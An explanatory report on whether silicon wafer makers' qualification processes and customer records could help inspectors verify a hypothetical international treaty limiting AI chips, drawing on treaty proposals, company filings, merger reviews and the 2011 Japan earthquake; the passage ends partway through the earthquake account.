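# Silicon wafer supplier qualification and customer records as a way to monitor an AI chip treaty

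## Why would inspectors of an AI treaty care who supplies a fab with wafers?

A silicon wafer is a thin, polished disc of very pure crystalline silicon, and nearly every computer chip starts as a small patch on the surface of one. To make wafers, a company melts purified silicon, draws a single large crystal from the melt, saws it into slices and polishes each slice until it is almost perfectly flat. Advanced chips use wafers 300 mm across. The two main types are polished wafers, which ship without further layers, and epitaxial wafers, which have another layer of silicon grown on the polished surface.

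A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. It builds up circuits on each wafer layer by layer, which takes months for an advanced chip, and a saw later cuts the wafer into individual chips. The usual measure of a fab's activity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it puts into production in a given period, typically a month. Wafer starts don't measure how many working chips a fab produces, because some of the chips on any wafer are faulty.

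Most of the best-known AI chip companies own no fabs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, and fabs then manufacture them. The fabs buy their wafers from specialists rather than growing the silicon crystals themselves. Even TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the most advanced processors, does this. So every AI chip begins as a wafer that a fab had to buy. A finished AI accelerator contains silicon from several wafers, since it combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in other fabs on other wafers.

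Five companies dominate the wafer trade: Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names the two Japanese firms as major suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites a 2021 source that puts the top five's market share at 90 percent. None of the five has its headquarters in the United States or China, the two countries that an AI treaty would most need to bind. The US and Chinese governments would therefore be relying on sales records held by companies based elsewhere.

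### Why a treaty would reach back to the fab

No treaty that limits AI chips is in force, and no international inspectorate exists to check compliance with one. There is a small literature of proposals, and most of it concentrates on chips because they are physical and expensive, and frontier AI needs thousands of them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that the AI computing a state has declared follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing, such as a secret data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

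Inspectors can check a declared data centre by visiting it, but to rule out a hidden one they have to show that it doesn't exist. They could try to do this by showing that no chips could have reached such a place, which means tracing the chip supply back to the fabs. An undeclared fab (a fab, or part of one, that a state has hidden from inspectors) could supply a secret data centre with unregistered chips, but it would still need wafers.

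A serious violation would not need very many wafers. A 300 mm wafer holds a little over sixty processors the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of about 814 square millimetres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumed for a rough calculation that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. Making that many processors would take roughly 160 to 1,600 wafers, or twice as many if half the chips fail, plus whatever the memory requires. By comparison, a large fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month.

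A declared fab could hide a few hundred extra wafers among its ordinary deliveries, and inspectors would need a very accurate count of its purchases to notice them. But any delivery of wafers to a site that is supposed to have no fab is suspicious.

### What the proposals would monitor

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Members would ban the largest AI training runs and keep every cluster above a set size in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 H100s or the equivalent, which is fewer chips than one good wafer yields.

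Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of fabs and of "key inputs to chip production", so that every new AI chip is monitored until it is installed in a declared facility and nobody sets up an unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The coalition's executive council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year, and counting wafers might help inspectors check compliance with that cap.

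In their notes, the drafters name only one key input, and it is not wafers but extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet, so wafers could be added as a key input without changing the article. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

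Another version of the treaty appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its notes on chip production match those of the MIRI draft almost word for word, including the judgement that the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". Both recommend starting with memory, processors, the later production steps and EUV machines. Because the notes are nearly identical, their agreement about what to monitor is not independent evidence.

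Scher and Thiergart (2024) list a wider range of measures in MIRI's earlier verification report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. These include a registry of key production facilities, documents that follow components from firm to firm, and fab inspections that use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. The audits would presumably cover the stock of blank wafers. They also consider tracking the whole chain from raw materials to EUV machines, which they estimate would need one to three years of preparation, but they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

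That doubt applies strongly to wafers, because the fab processes that produce AI processors also produce smartphone chips, and both kinds of chip start from the same kind of wafer. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a country's AI chips from its total wafer purchases, but they would learn more by comparing one fab's purchases with what that fab claims to make.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that governments search customs data for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials. A surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities require would count as a warning. They note that a country could avoid this check by making the chips at home. Customs data would also miss some wafer deliveries. When a Japanese wafer maker supplies a fab in Japan, the wafers cross no border, and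 only the companies' own books would show the delivery.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone could build a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody could currently hide one capable of making frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. They worry that this will change as the regulated threshold falls. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing (Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold saving every year), so a treaty would have to forbid ever smaller amounts of computing. Eventually a smaller, simpler fab would be enough to break the rules, and building one covertly would become feasible.

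Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even a small fab is bigger and easier to find than the data centre it would supply, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before covert fabs became the main problem. This weakens the case for watching wafers. Their proposal for fabs is to track chip-making equipment, and it does not include materials such as wafers.

Their argument concerns secret fabs, but a state could also cheat in a known fab by running more wafers than it reports. This requires no new building and is possible now. Koopmanschap and Barten would address it by tracking each chip from fabrication onwards, which works as long as nobody falsifies the tracking. An outside count of the wafers entering the fab would be a check on that tracking.

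They also tabulate the policies in eight earlier proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, but only three include fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The table has rows for export controls on fab equipment and for financial intelligence, but none for materials or their suppliers.

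### The missing wafer makers

None of these proposals, in the parts on chip production, suggests using wafer makers' records of who bought which wafers, in what quantity, and where the wafers went. Silicon wafers are named in just one further paper from MIRI, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which includes them among the material inputs that governments might restrict, alongside critical equipment such as EUV machines. The paper rates the technical readiness of such restrictions as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort.

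Barnett and colleagues treat wafers as something to withhold. Wafer sales might also be a source of information, since a government can hardly restrict wafers without learning who buys them. The link between wafer orders and compliance would be closest under another plan in the same paper, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, because a fab that is supposed to have shut down should no longer be ordering wafers.

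The closest thing to a proposal for using customer records is a single line in an appendix to Baker's 2023 report. Baker considers ways a state might produce AI chips in secret. If the state under-reports the output of a declared fab or hides extra machines inside one, Baker suggests that inspectors monitor the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of materials. If the state builds an undeclared fab, inspectors cannot check its procurement because they do not know it exists, so Baker suggests that they monitor the sales of fab suppliers instead. Wafer makers are fab suppliers, though Baker does not name them. Baker offers the scheme as a demonstration that verification could work with methods familiar from nuclear arms control, and labels it "not a policy suggestion".

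Another proposal would use the fab's own records. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a Substack post by nacicankaya, proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its production history now, so that anyone could detect a later change to the records. The concern is that once the stakes are high, people will suspect TSMC of having altered them under pressure. However, a fingerprint cannot show that the entries were true when TSMC made them. To check that, inspectors would want separate records from a company with no stake in TSMC's, and a wafer maker's delivery records are a natural candidate.

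The neglect of wafers is understandable, because EUV machines are a much narrower bottleneck, with one manufacturer against five large ones for wafers, and are far more specific to advanced chips. But a fab buys a lithography machine once and runs it for years, so controls on sales don't affect machines already in place. Scher and colleagues also note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. Wafers are one of the few things a fab must keep buying after it has its tools, because it uses them up every day.

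### Two claims to test

The case for wafer monitoring rests on two claims. One is that a fab cannot change wafer suppliers quietly. Before a fab uses a given wafer from a supplier's plant, it has to qualify that wafer, which means testing it and approving it for production. This takes months or years. If a state orders wafers for an undeclared fab from the usual supplier, the order shows up in that supplier's books. If it turns to a new supplier to avoid this, it has to go through qualification, and the delay and the test orders might reveal the fab. On this view, lock-in, the cost and delay that keep a fab from moving to a supplier it has not qualified, makes an undeclared fab easier for inspectors to detect.

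The other claim is that wafer makers in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea would tell an inspectorate how many wafers each customer buys. Those figures are commercial secrets, and the companies' best customers are the fabs that would be inspected. No channel exists for such reports, so there is no direct evidence of what the companies would do. Indirect evidence comes from company filings, merger inquiries, past supply disruptions, secrecy law and the record of earlier inspection regimes.

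Either claim could hold without the other. Customer records would be useful even if fabs could change suppliers overnight, as long as every supplier reported. And a switch might become public through filings or the trade press without any wafer maker's help. But the claim about switching is easy to overrate, because the companies involved can see a switch that inspectors may miss. The fab and its new supplier know about it from the first test wafer, and the old supplier finds out when its orders shrink. An inspectorate learns of it only if one of those companies reports it or the change leaves public evidence.

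## How does a fab qualify a wafer supplier, and how long does it take?

A blank 300 mm wafer costs about $100. After an advanced fab has processed it, it may be worth well over $10,000, and a flaw in the silicon can stay hidden until most of that processing is done. A bad wafer can therefore cost a fab far more than a cheaper one would save, so the fab tests a new supplier's wafers at length before relying on them. Each chip maker has its own procedure, but the sequence is broadly similar across the industry.

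### From specification to volume orders

The fab and the supplier first agree on a specification, which sets the wafer's diameter, thickness, flatness, electrical conductivity and oxygen content, and the number of stray particles allowed on its surface. Wafers are much less standardized than they look. SunEdison Semiconductor's *Form 10-K* for 2015, the annual report of a wafer maker that GlobalWafers later bought, reports about 1,965 products. The company had more than 30 field engineers, some assigned to particular customers, who led the qualification of new products. Agreeing on a specification takes weeks if the supplier already makes something close to it, and far longer if it has to develop a new kind of crystal.

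The supplier then makes sample wafers. It has to use the line that will later fill the orders, because the fab could learn little about ordinary deliveries from samples made in a laboratory. A batch takes several weeks.

When the samples arrive, the fab measures them against the specification. This takes only days, but the fab learns little from it, because some properties of a wafer appear only when the fab heats it. For instance, SunEdison Semiconductor sold a wafer designed to draw impurities away from its surface during chipmaking, and measurements on arrival could not fully confirm that it worked. A new supplier may therefore begin by selling test wafers, which fabs use to check their machines and never make into chips. Test wafers generally have looser specifications.

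Trial production is the slowest part. The fab puts the new wafers through its real process, usually in lots of 25, and often splits a lot so that wafers from the old and new suppliers pass through the same machines in the same weeks. Any difference in the results is then more likely to come from the silicon. An advanced wafer commonly spends around three months in the fab. Giving a lot priority shortens only its wait between machines.

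At the end of those months the fab compares yield, the share of chips that work. One split lot gives only an imprecise comparison. Suppose that 70 percent of processors normally work and that each wafer holds 60 of them, about right for a chip the size of an H100. Twelve wafers from each supplier give 720 chips per supplier, and chance alone can easily make the two yields differ by almost 5 percentage points (two standard errors, or 2 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 720) ≈ 0.048). To detect a loss of one point with the same confidence, the fab would need about 280 wafers from each supplier, or eleven full lots of each. The real number is higher because faults tend to cluster on particular wafers. Smaller chips reduce the number of wafers needed. With 600 chips on a wafer, the same calculation gives 28 wafers from each supplier.

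A single point is worth detecting. A fab that started 30,000 such wafers a month would lose 18,000 processors a month to it.

The chip maker also tests whether working chips will last, by packaging some of them and running them hot for weeks to bring out early failures. A standard test under AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for integrated circuits, lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AEC-Q100 doesn't apply to AI processors in data centres, but their makers run similar life tests. Engineers can raise the temperature to age a chip faster, but too much heat causes failures that would never happen in normal use.

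Meanwhile the chip maker audits the supplier's plant. The auditors examine how the plant controls its process, traces a bad wafer back to a particular crystal, and responds when a measurement drifts. The visit takes days. Correcting the problems they find can take months, but this usually happens while trial lots are still in the fab, so it need not add to the total time.

Some chip makers then need their own customers to approve the new supplier. When the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (2021) examined GlobalWafers' proposed purchase of Siltronic, it asked wafer buyers and rival suppliers about the market. Some of them listed end-customer approval among the reasons switching suppliers is hard, along with the sensitivity of the product and the time qualification takes. Customer approval is the hardest step to predict, because the fab has to wait for another company, which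 may want to run its own tests.

After approval, the fab raises its orders gradually, partly out of ordinary caution and partly because a small yield loss shows up only across many wafers. The first months of buying are, in effect, still part of the test.

For an advanced chip, qualification takes at least roughly five months, assuming the first lot goes well and the supplier had samples ready. That includes three months in the fab, then two or three weeks for packaging and electrical testing, then six weeks of life testing. Simpler chips spend less time in the fab and can finish sooner.

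### What an approval covers

A fab approves a particular wafer product, never a supplier as a whole, even though people in the industry talk of a "qualified supplier".

According to the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore, a supplier must qualify separately for each type of wafer before a fab can buy and use it. Logic chips, which include processors, generally need epitaxial wafers, while memory chips need polished ones. An AI accelerator uses both kinds of chip, so it depends on at least two sets of approvals. One wafer buyer told the Commission that polished wafers are harder to get right, because the extra layer of an epitaxial wafer can go on top of a lower-quality base.

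A change of wafer diameter also requires a new qualification. A fab rarely changes diameter, because its machines accept only one size, but a supplier with twenty years of good 200 mm deliveries still has to qualify at 300 mm.

The third limit is that a qualification generally covers only one plant. SunEdison Semiconductor told investors that its customers generally required each facility that made their wafers to be qualified. This is because two plants with the same recipe can produce slightly different silicon. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, explains in *SIA Comments Polysilicon Section 232 Investigation* (2025) that some parameters of the final chip are first set while the crystal grows. A crystal for 300 mm wafers can be seven feet long and weigh 600 pounds, and its properties depend on the temperature of the melt and on how fast the machine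 pulls and turns it.

Wafer makers try to reduce that difference. Siltronic says in its *Annual Report 2025* that standardised processes and largely identical machinery make qualification simpler for its customers. SunEdison Semiconductor had installed uniform tools for a similar reason, and in many cases customers had approved several of its sites for the same product. That helped in March 2011, when the earthquake and tsunami in Japan disrupted its plant there. The company quickly moved production of 200 mm wafers to other plants that customers had already qualified or were qualifying.

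Approval can even depend on where the raw silicon comes from. SunEdison Semiconductor turned to a new Korean source of polysilicon (the purified silicon melted to make wafers) when the Texas factory that had supplied much of it stopped production. The company listed "starting customer qualifications" among the steps the change required, although the same plants would still make the wafers.

The industry's supplier codes also distinguish between companies within the same corporate group. *AUX001-0626* (2026), a list of these codes from SEMI, the chip equipment and materials association, has separate entries for GlobalWafers' Japanese and American companies.

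Fabs therefore run qualifications all the time, mostly for routine reasons. When a wafer maker opens or closes a plant or changes its source of silicon, its customers start testing. Few of these qualifications involve a new supplier.

### Why the estimates run from three months to three years

SunEdison Semiconductor said that qualifying a facility usually takes three to six months, and up to a year for certain products. These figures are for the most favourable case, in which the customer already uses the same product from another of the supplier's plants, so the specification exists and there is nothing to develop. The company also had a reason to give investors a low figure, since it was presenting its spread of plants as protection against disasters.

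The longest published estimate, from the Singaporean inquiry, is 12 to 36 months, depending on what the chips are for. This is the time customers would need to qualify a new type of wafer, rather than a new supplier. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore cites seven written replies and interviews for the estimate, which is decent evidence, but it withheld the respondents' names from the published decision. Some may have been wafer makers that wanted to stress how hard their business is to enter.

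The most important case for a treaty is a fab buying the wafer type it already uses from a company it has never bought from, and neither figure covers it. The new supplier would know how to make the wafer but would have no record with the fab. Qualification would probably take longer than approving a known supplier's second plant but less time than approving a wafer type nobody has used before, so perhaps one to two years for a commercial fab making advanced chips. This is a guess interpolated from two figures that measure different things.

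Siltronic's new 300 mm plant in Singapore is the best-documented recent case. The company decided to build it in July 2021 and announced its first wafers on 7 November 2023 (Silicon Saxony, *Siltronic*, 2023). The chief executive, Michael Heckmeier, described them as test wafers that had come slightly ahead of schedule (Silicon Semiconductor, *Siltronic AG produces first wafers in its new Singapore fab*). The plant went into operation at the start of 2024. At the opening that June, Siltronic expected the plant to take several years to reach full capacity, and Fortune (2024) reported that it would be able to make 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

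Customers took longer to approve it. On the company's call for the second quarter of 2024 (transcript titled *Siltronic AG*), management called customer qualifications the major focus of the year. By the annual results, it expected the major ones by mid-2025, according to Quartr's *Siltronic (WAF) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026). In July 2025, Siltronic announced that it had completed important qualifications in the first half of the year. Those qualifications came between 14 and 20 months after the first test wafers.

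Siltronic's 14 to 20 months is longer than SunEdison Semiconductor's upper limit of a year, even though Siltronic already ran a 300 mm plant on the same site and its customers knew its wafers well. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Siltronic's includes the time it needed to get a new factory running properly. It also covers many products and customers, so any single customer may have needed much less time. Demand was also poor, and chip makers with large stocks of wafers had no reason to hurry through tests of a plant whose output they didn't yet need. In a shortage, the same customers might have moved faster.

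Outsiders can use the company's accounts to date the Singapore plant's approval to within a few months, though they can't tell which customers approved it or for which wafers. A company starts to depreciate a plant, spreading its cost over its working life, when the plant is ready for its intended use. On the 2024 call, management expected depreciation to begin in the fourth quarter of that year, but it began in August 2025. On the second-quarter call for 2025, management explained that completed qualifications for prime wafers, the grade used to make chips, had allowed depreciation to begin (transcript in Stock Alarm, 2025).

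GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, has followed a similar course. When the company broke ground in 2022, it expected construction, equipment installation, customer sampling and mass production within two years, according to Evertiq's *GlobalWafers has broken ground on new Texas wafer fab*. The first wafers left the plant in the first quarter of 2025, and Lapedus's *Taiwan Firm Boosts U.S. Silicon Wafer Industry* reported that the plant was still in the qualification stage later that year. In May 2026, Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) said the company's expansion projects were moving from investment to ramp-up and qualification, and the Taipei Times (2026) also reported that new lines were still ramping up. Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) investor relations material* (2026), from November, forecasts that new capacity will support results from the first quarter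 of 2027.

That would be two years after the first shipment from Texas. But GlobalWafers was expanding at several sites at once, and the 2026 reports don't distinguish slow qualification by customers from slow construction or weak demand. They are consistent with a qualification of one to two years but don't show that it took that long.

Firm dates are harder to find for the other large wafer makers. *SK Siltron begins 300mm wafer production at KRW2.3 trillion Gumi plant* (Wang, 2026) reports that the South Korean company had begun volume production and customer shipments from its expansion by July 2026. At least one customer had presumably approved the new line by then, but the date testing began is not public. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO disclose little about individual qualifications.

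All of these durations come from commercial companies, which qualify wafers because a hidden flaw would lose them money and damage their reputation. A fab can physically make chips on untested wafers. A state that wanted AI chips quickly could measure the wafers on arrival, start production and accept whatever yield it got. With no end customer to satisfy, it could also skip the life tests and replace chips as they failed. Its first chips would then be ready after about three months in the fab, with no qualification period beforehand.

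A small covert programme could have all the processors it needed, leaving aside the memory, before a commercial fab had finished testing a new supplier's wafers. The 280 wafers that a careful fab would want from the supplier to rule out a one-percentage-point loss of yield would hold about 11,800 working processors at a yield of 70 percent. Baker's rough threshold for a serious violation starts at 10,000 chips.

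In a large or long-running programme, however, a state would want most of the same tests for its own benefit, because a poor yield becomes expensive over tens of thousands of wafers. The qualification times of months or years in company reports are a fair guide to how a commercial fab behaves, but they would be a poor basis for assuming that a determined cheat must wait as long.

### Process change notices

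Once a fab has approved a wafer, neither side is supposed to change anything important without telling the other. When a supplier wants to alter its process, it files a request with the chip maker. Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips, divides such requests into five phases in its *Supplier Process Change Request Work Instructions*: triage, evaluation, approval, implementation and closure. A Qorvo quality engineer decides whether the change needs full approval or only a notification. Suppliers must also make sure that their own suppliers have processes for following the same rules. A similar form from Texas Instruments lists silicon as a material category and has fields for the supplier's name and address, the risk of a supply interruption and the benefit to Texas Instruments, such as a lower price.

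These forms stay between the two companies. Others learn of a change when the chip maker sends its own customers a process change notice. The main rules for these notices come from JEDEC, the microelectronics industry's standards body. Its older standard, *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2011), covered how to classify a change, what to tell customers, how they should respond and what records to keep. J-STD-046 replaced it in July 2016. The current edition, J-STD-046A, *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (November 2025), applies to suppliers of electronic products and their components, and to the customers a change affects.

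In its *Quality Policies*, Altera promises at least 90 days' notice of a product or process change. Under NXP Semiconductors' *Change Management and Customer Communication*, a customer that has not acknowledged a notice within 30 days counts as having accepted it. Most changes can therefore go ahead without the customer's explicit consent. Car makers are stricter and use a separate production part approval process, in which a supplier documents its design and production process for the customer to approve. AEC-Q100 also gives guidance on which stress tests a chip maker should repeat after different kinds of change.

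Whether a new wafer supplier calls for a notice depends partly on the chip maker's judgement. On its *Product change notification (PCN)* page, which follows J-STD-046, Texas Instruments promises a notice for major changes that affect a product's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability. A chip maker that has just spent a year showing that two wafers are equivalent could argue that switching between them does none of these things. ECIA (2015), a position paper from the electronic components trade association, proposed revising the older standard to include a broader set of examples of changes that may count as major. One was a change in "material and material source", which would cover a new wafer supplier.

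Some chip makers do send a notice, and a few of these notices are public. The Californian company EPC makes power transistors from gallium nitride on a silicon base. EPC's *Substrate Vendor Alternate* (2025), published on 9 September 2025, announces that the company has qualified Wafer Works, a Taiwanese wafer maker, as a second supplier of silicon substrates. According to the notice, Wafer Works is certified to IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard. The approval covers only the part numbers listed in an appendix, and the title includes "Part III", so EPC seems to have approved the new wafers for one group of products at a time.

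Anyone can read this notice online and learn who the new supplier is, which products will use its wafers and roughly when. But it comes from a power transistor company with many small customers. A foundry such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, deals with its large customers directly and under confidentiality agreements, so its notices seldom become public.

The timing of a notice also limits what it can reveal. EPC announced a qualification that was already complete, after the samples, trial lots and tests were finished. The two companies' internal records of it began much earlier.

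### The traces each step leaves

Private companies hold most of that trail, and how long they keep it depends mainly on company policy. One fairly firm rule comes from IATF 16949, which requires certified companies to keep part approvals, purchase orders and contracts for as long as a product is in production or service, plus one calendar year, unless a customer or regulator specifies otherwise. Many wafer makers are certified because they sell to makers of car chips. Tax and accounting laws also require companies to keep invoices and similar records for a number of years that varies by country. No such general rule requires them to keep test data or machine logs.

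The table describes a commercial fab that follows the usual steps. A fab that skipped the trials or had no outside customers would leave fewer of these traces, but someone would still have to make and deliver its wafers.

| Step | What it leaves behind | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agreed specification, part number, correspondence | Fab and wafer maker | Usually the life of the product; contracts one year more under IATF 16949 |
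| Sample wafers | Crystal and production records, delivery papers, customs entry if the wafers cross a border | Wafer maker, carrier, fab, customs authority | Years for tax and customs papers; company policy for production records |
| Measurement on arrival | Supplier's certificate, the fab's own measurements | Fab; certificate also with wafer maker | Company policy |
| Trial production | History of each lot, including which wafers went into it | Fab | Company policy |
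| Yield and reliability tests | Test data, qualification report | Chip maker; sometimes a summary with the wafer maker or customers | Company policy; longer for car parts |
| Plant audit | Audit report, list of corrections, visitor and travel records | Chip maker and wafer maker | Company policy, often until after the next audit |
| Internal approval | Change request, entry in the list of approved suppliers | Chip maker; request also with wafer maker | Usually the life of the product |
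| Customer approval | Process change notice, any reply, part approval for car chips | Chip maker and affected customers; occasionally a public website | Life of the product plus one year for car part approvals; otherwise company policy |
| Rising volume | Orders, invoices, delivery records, reports on consignment stock (wafers that the supplier owns until the fab takes them) | Wafer maker and fab | Years, under tax and accounting law |
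| Approval of a whole new plant | Earnings calls, annual reports, start of depreciation | Public | Indefinitely |

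## How freely do fabs move between wafer suppliers?

Large fabs usually keep two or more qualified suppliers for the same wafer, a practice called multi-sourcing. They can move orders between those suppliers without testing the wafers again, so a slow qualification process ties a fab to its supplier only if the fab has approved no others.

The best evidence on how freely fabs move between wafer suppliers comes from competition authorities' reviews of a proposed merger. In December 2020 GlobalWafers agreed to buy Siltronic, which would have cut the number of large wafer makers from five to four. The authorities had to decide whether chip makers would still have enough choice, so they asked them how they buy wafers. The authorities discussed below all cleared the deal, but it lapsed at the end of January 2022 because the German government had not given its separate foreign investment approval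 in time.

### What the merger authorities heard

The most detailed published account of switching is the *Grounds of Decision* (2021) from the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS). CCCS contacted 20 competitors of the two companies and 26 wafer customers. Eighteen replied, 17 of them substantively. They indicated that customers generally qualify several suppliers for each wafer product. Most said customers could move fairly easily among the suppliers they had already qualified, though some added that this depends on those suppliers having spare capacity. CCCS also heard that taking on a new supplier is difficult.

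A survey this small can show that a practice is normal, but not much more. It doesn't show what share of a fab's wafers has a second source, or how many wafers move between suppliers in a typical quarter. Some of the statements also have little support. CCCS cites only one call and one written reply for the statement that fabs move easily among qualified suppliers. The closely related statement that wafers from different qualified suppliers are interchangeable has more support, with ten calls and replies cited for it and one respondent disagreeing.

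The respondents aren't named, so readers can't tell which answers came from wafer makers and which from customers, and the two groups had different interests. GlobalWafers wanted approval. According to CCCS's *Proposed Acquisition of Siltronic AG by GlobalWafers Co., Ltd* (2021), a public summary of the case, GlobalWafers argued that customers typically have several suppliers qualified for each product and that suppliers compete fiercely for volume even after qualification. Rival wafer makers could expect to gain if the merger pushed prices up, so they also had a reason to call switching easy. Chip makers worried about prices had a reason to exaggerate how hard it was. The most believable answers are therefore those from customers who called switching easy, but the published decision doesn't include a count of them.

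The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had reached a similar view three months earlier after questioning numerous chip makers around the world. According to its *Semiconductor industry* (2021), wafer buyers rely on having several suppliers, and the strong buyers regularly negotiate prices with each supplier separately and shift quantities between them. The authority treated these shifts as one reason the leading wafer makers were unlikely to coordinate their behaviour after the merger. The statement is short and doesn't give the number of companies questioned, but it describes movement between suppliers as routine rather than merely possible.

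Japan cleared the deal in November 2021 after an in-depth second-phase review. The case report, which appears in the Japan Fair Trade Commission's policy evaluation *評価書* (2023), found that chip makers buy each type of wafer from more than one supplier and frequently change how much they buy from each qualified supplier.

The Commission also used economic models to estimate the merger's effect on prices. Models that treat each company's wafers as distinct products strongly suggested harm to competition, but the Commission gave more weight to a model that treats them as the same product, because it judged that wafers from different makers differ little. On 2020 data, this model implied that the merging companies' marginal costs would have to fall by 6.8 percent to keep the price of 300 mm polished wafers from rising, and by 4.5 percent for epitaxial ones. The Commission generally treats a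 figure above 5 percent as a sign of a possible problem and one above 10 percent as a sign of a serious one. The preferred model's milder results aren't further evidence that wafers are interchangeable, because the model assumes that they are.

These three inquiries are not fully independent. The Japanese officials exchanged information with their Singaporean and American counterparts, and because there are few large wafer buyers, all the authorities probably questioned some of the same ones. Still, the German authority decided first, and all three describe the same buying habits.

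The Japan Fair Trade Commission thought those habits gave chip makers strong bargaining power. CCCS was unsure, because a chip maker can't credibly threaten to move its orders when the other suppliers have no spare capacity.

### How long is the list?

A fab that buys from several suppliers can choose only among those that are capable. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published rough market shares for 2020 without naming the other competitors. It rounded the figures, so they don't always add up to 100%.

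| Wafer type | GlobalWafers | Siltronic | Other large suppliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm polished | 15% | 15% | 30%, 20%, 20% | 0–5% |
| 300 mm epitaxial | 10% | 15% | 35%, 30%, 15% | 0–5% |
| 200 mm float-zone polished | 5% | 50% | 25%, 15% | 0–5% |

Five companies supplied nearly all the wafers in both 300 mm markets. Fabs may have fewer practical choices for the wafers used to make AI processors. One respondent told CCCS that Siltronic competes more closely with Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in 300 mm epitaxial wafers for advanced uses, which suggests about three practical suppliers. Several other respondents, however, considered all five to be on an equal footing.

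CCCS found that newer wafer makers, many of them Chinese, had generally failed to meet customers' requirements for 300 mm wafers, and it doubted that they would put much pressure on the five within two years. That judgement is more than five years old. Chinese companies have since added a great deal of 300 mm capacity, so a Chinese fab today probably has more domestic suppliers to choose from than the 2020 shares suggest.

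Very few companies make float-zone wafers, which go mainly into power electronics. They melt a rod of silicon one zone at a time with an electric coil instead of pulling a crystal from a crucible. China's market regulator singled out this product when it reviewed the merger. Ashurst's *SAMR conditionally approves two mergers in the technology sector*, a law firm's summary, says the regulator calculated that the merged company would hold 55 to 60 percent of the world market for 200 mm float-zone wafers, which fits the Japanese figures. PYMNTS's *China approves Germany Taiwan chip deal* reported that the regulator approved the merger in January 2022 on condition that GlobalWafers sell its float-zone business, part of a Danish unit called Topsil.

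The Chinese regulator also required the merged company to keep supplying Chinese customers with every type of wafer on fair terms, and to renew their contracts unless it had good reason not to. This could mean Chinese chip makers felt dependent on their existing suppliers. But the regulator imposed a similar supply condition on AMD's purchase of the chip designer Xilinx in the same month, so the requirement may just be a standard precaution. Nothing in the regulator's reported concerns suggests that buyers of 300 mm wafers lacked alternatives.

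### The 2011 earthquake

Surveys record whether companies say they could switch wafer suppliers, but the earthquake of 11 March 2011 forced some to do it. It shut wafer plants without warning and for reasons unrelated to their customers. Semiconportal's *Quake damage recovery list* includes four affected wafer makers: Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, Covalent Materials and MEMC (later renamed SunEdison Semiconductor).

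The largest loss was Shin-Etsu's plant at Shirakawa, in Fukushima prefecture. It had about 20 percent of the world's capacity for advanced wafers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011). DIGITIMES put the plant's capacity for 300 mm wafers at up to 800,000 a month, out of 1.2 million for the whole company.

Shin-Etsu said it would set up production at its other plants because it couldn't tell how long repairs at Shirakawa would take (PROCESS Worldwide, *Chemical Companies in Japan*). Within a week it was trying to raise output elsewhere, particularly of 300 mm wafers (CHEManager, *Shin-Etsu Reopens Plant, 2 Wafer Factories Closed*). By 11 April it had also begun shipping wafers made at Shirakawa before the earthquake (Evertiq, *Shin-Etsu stops production at optical fiber preform plant*, 2011). Shirakawa resumed partial production on 20 April,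 and the company aimed to restore full output by late June or July (CHEManager, *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June*, 2011).

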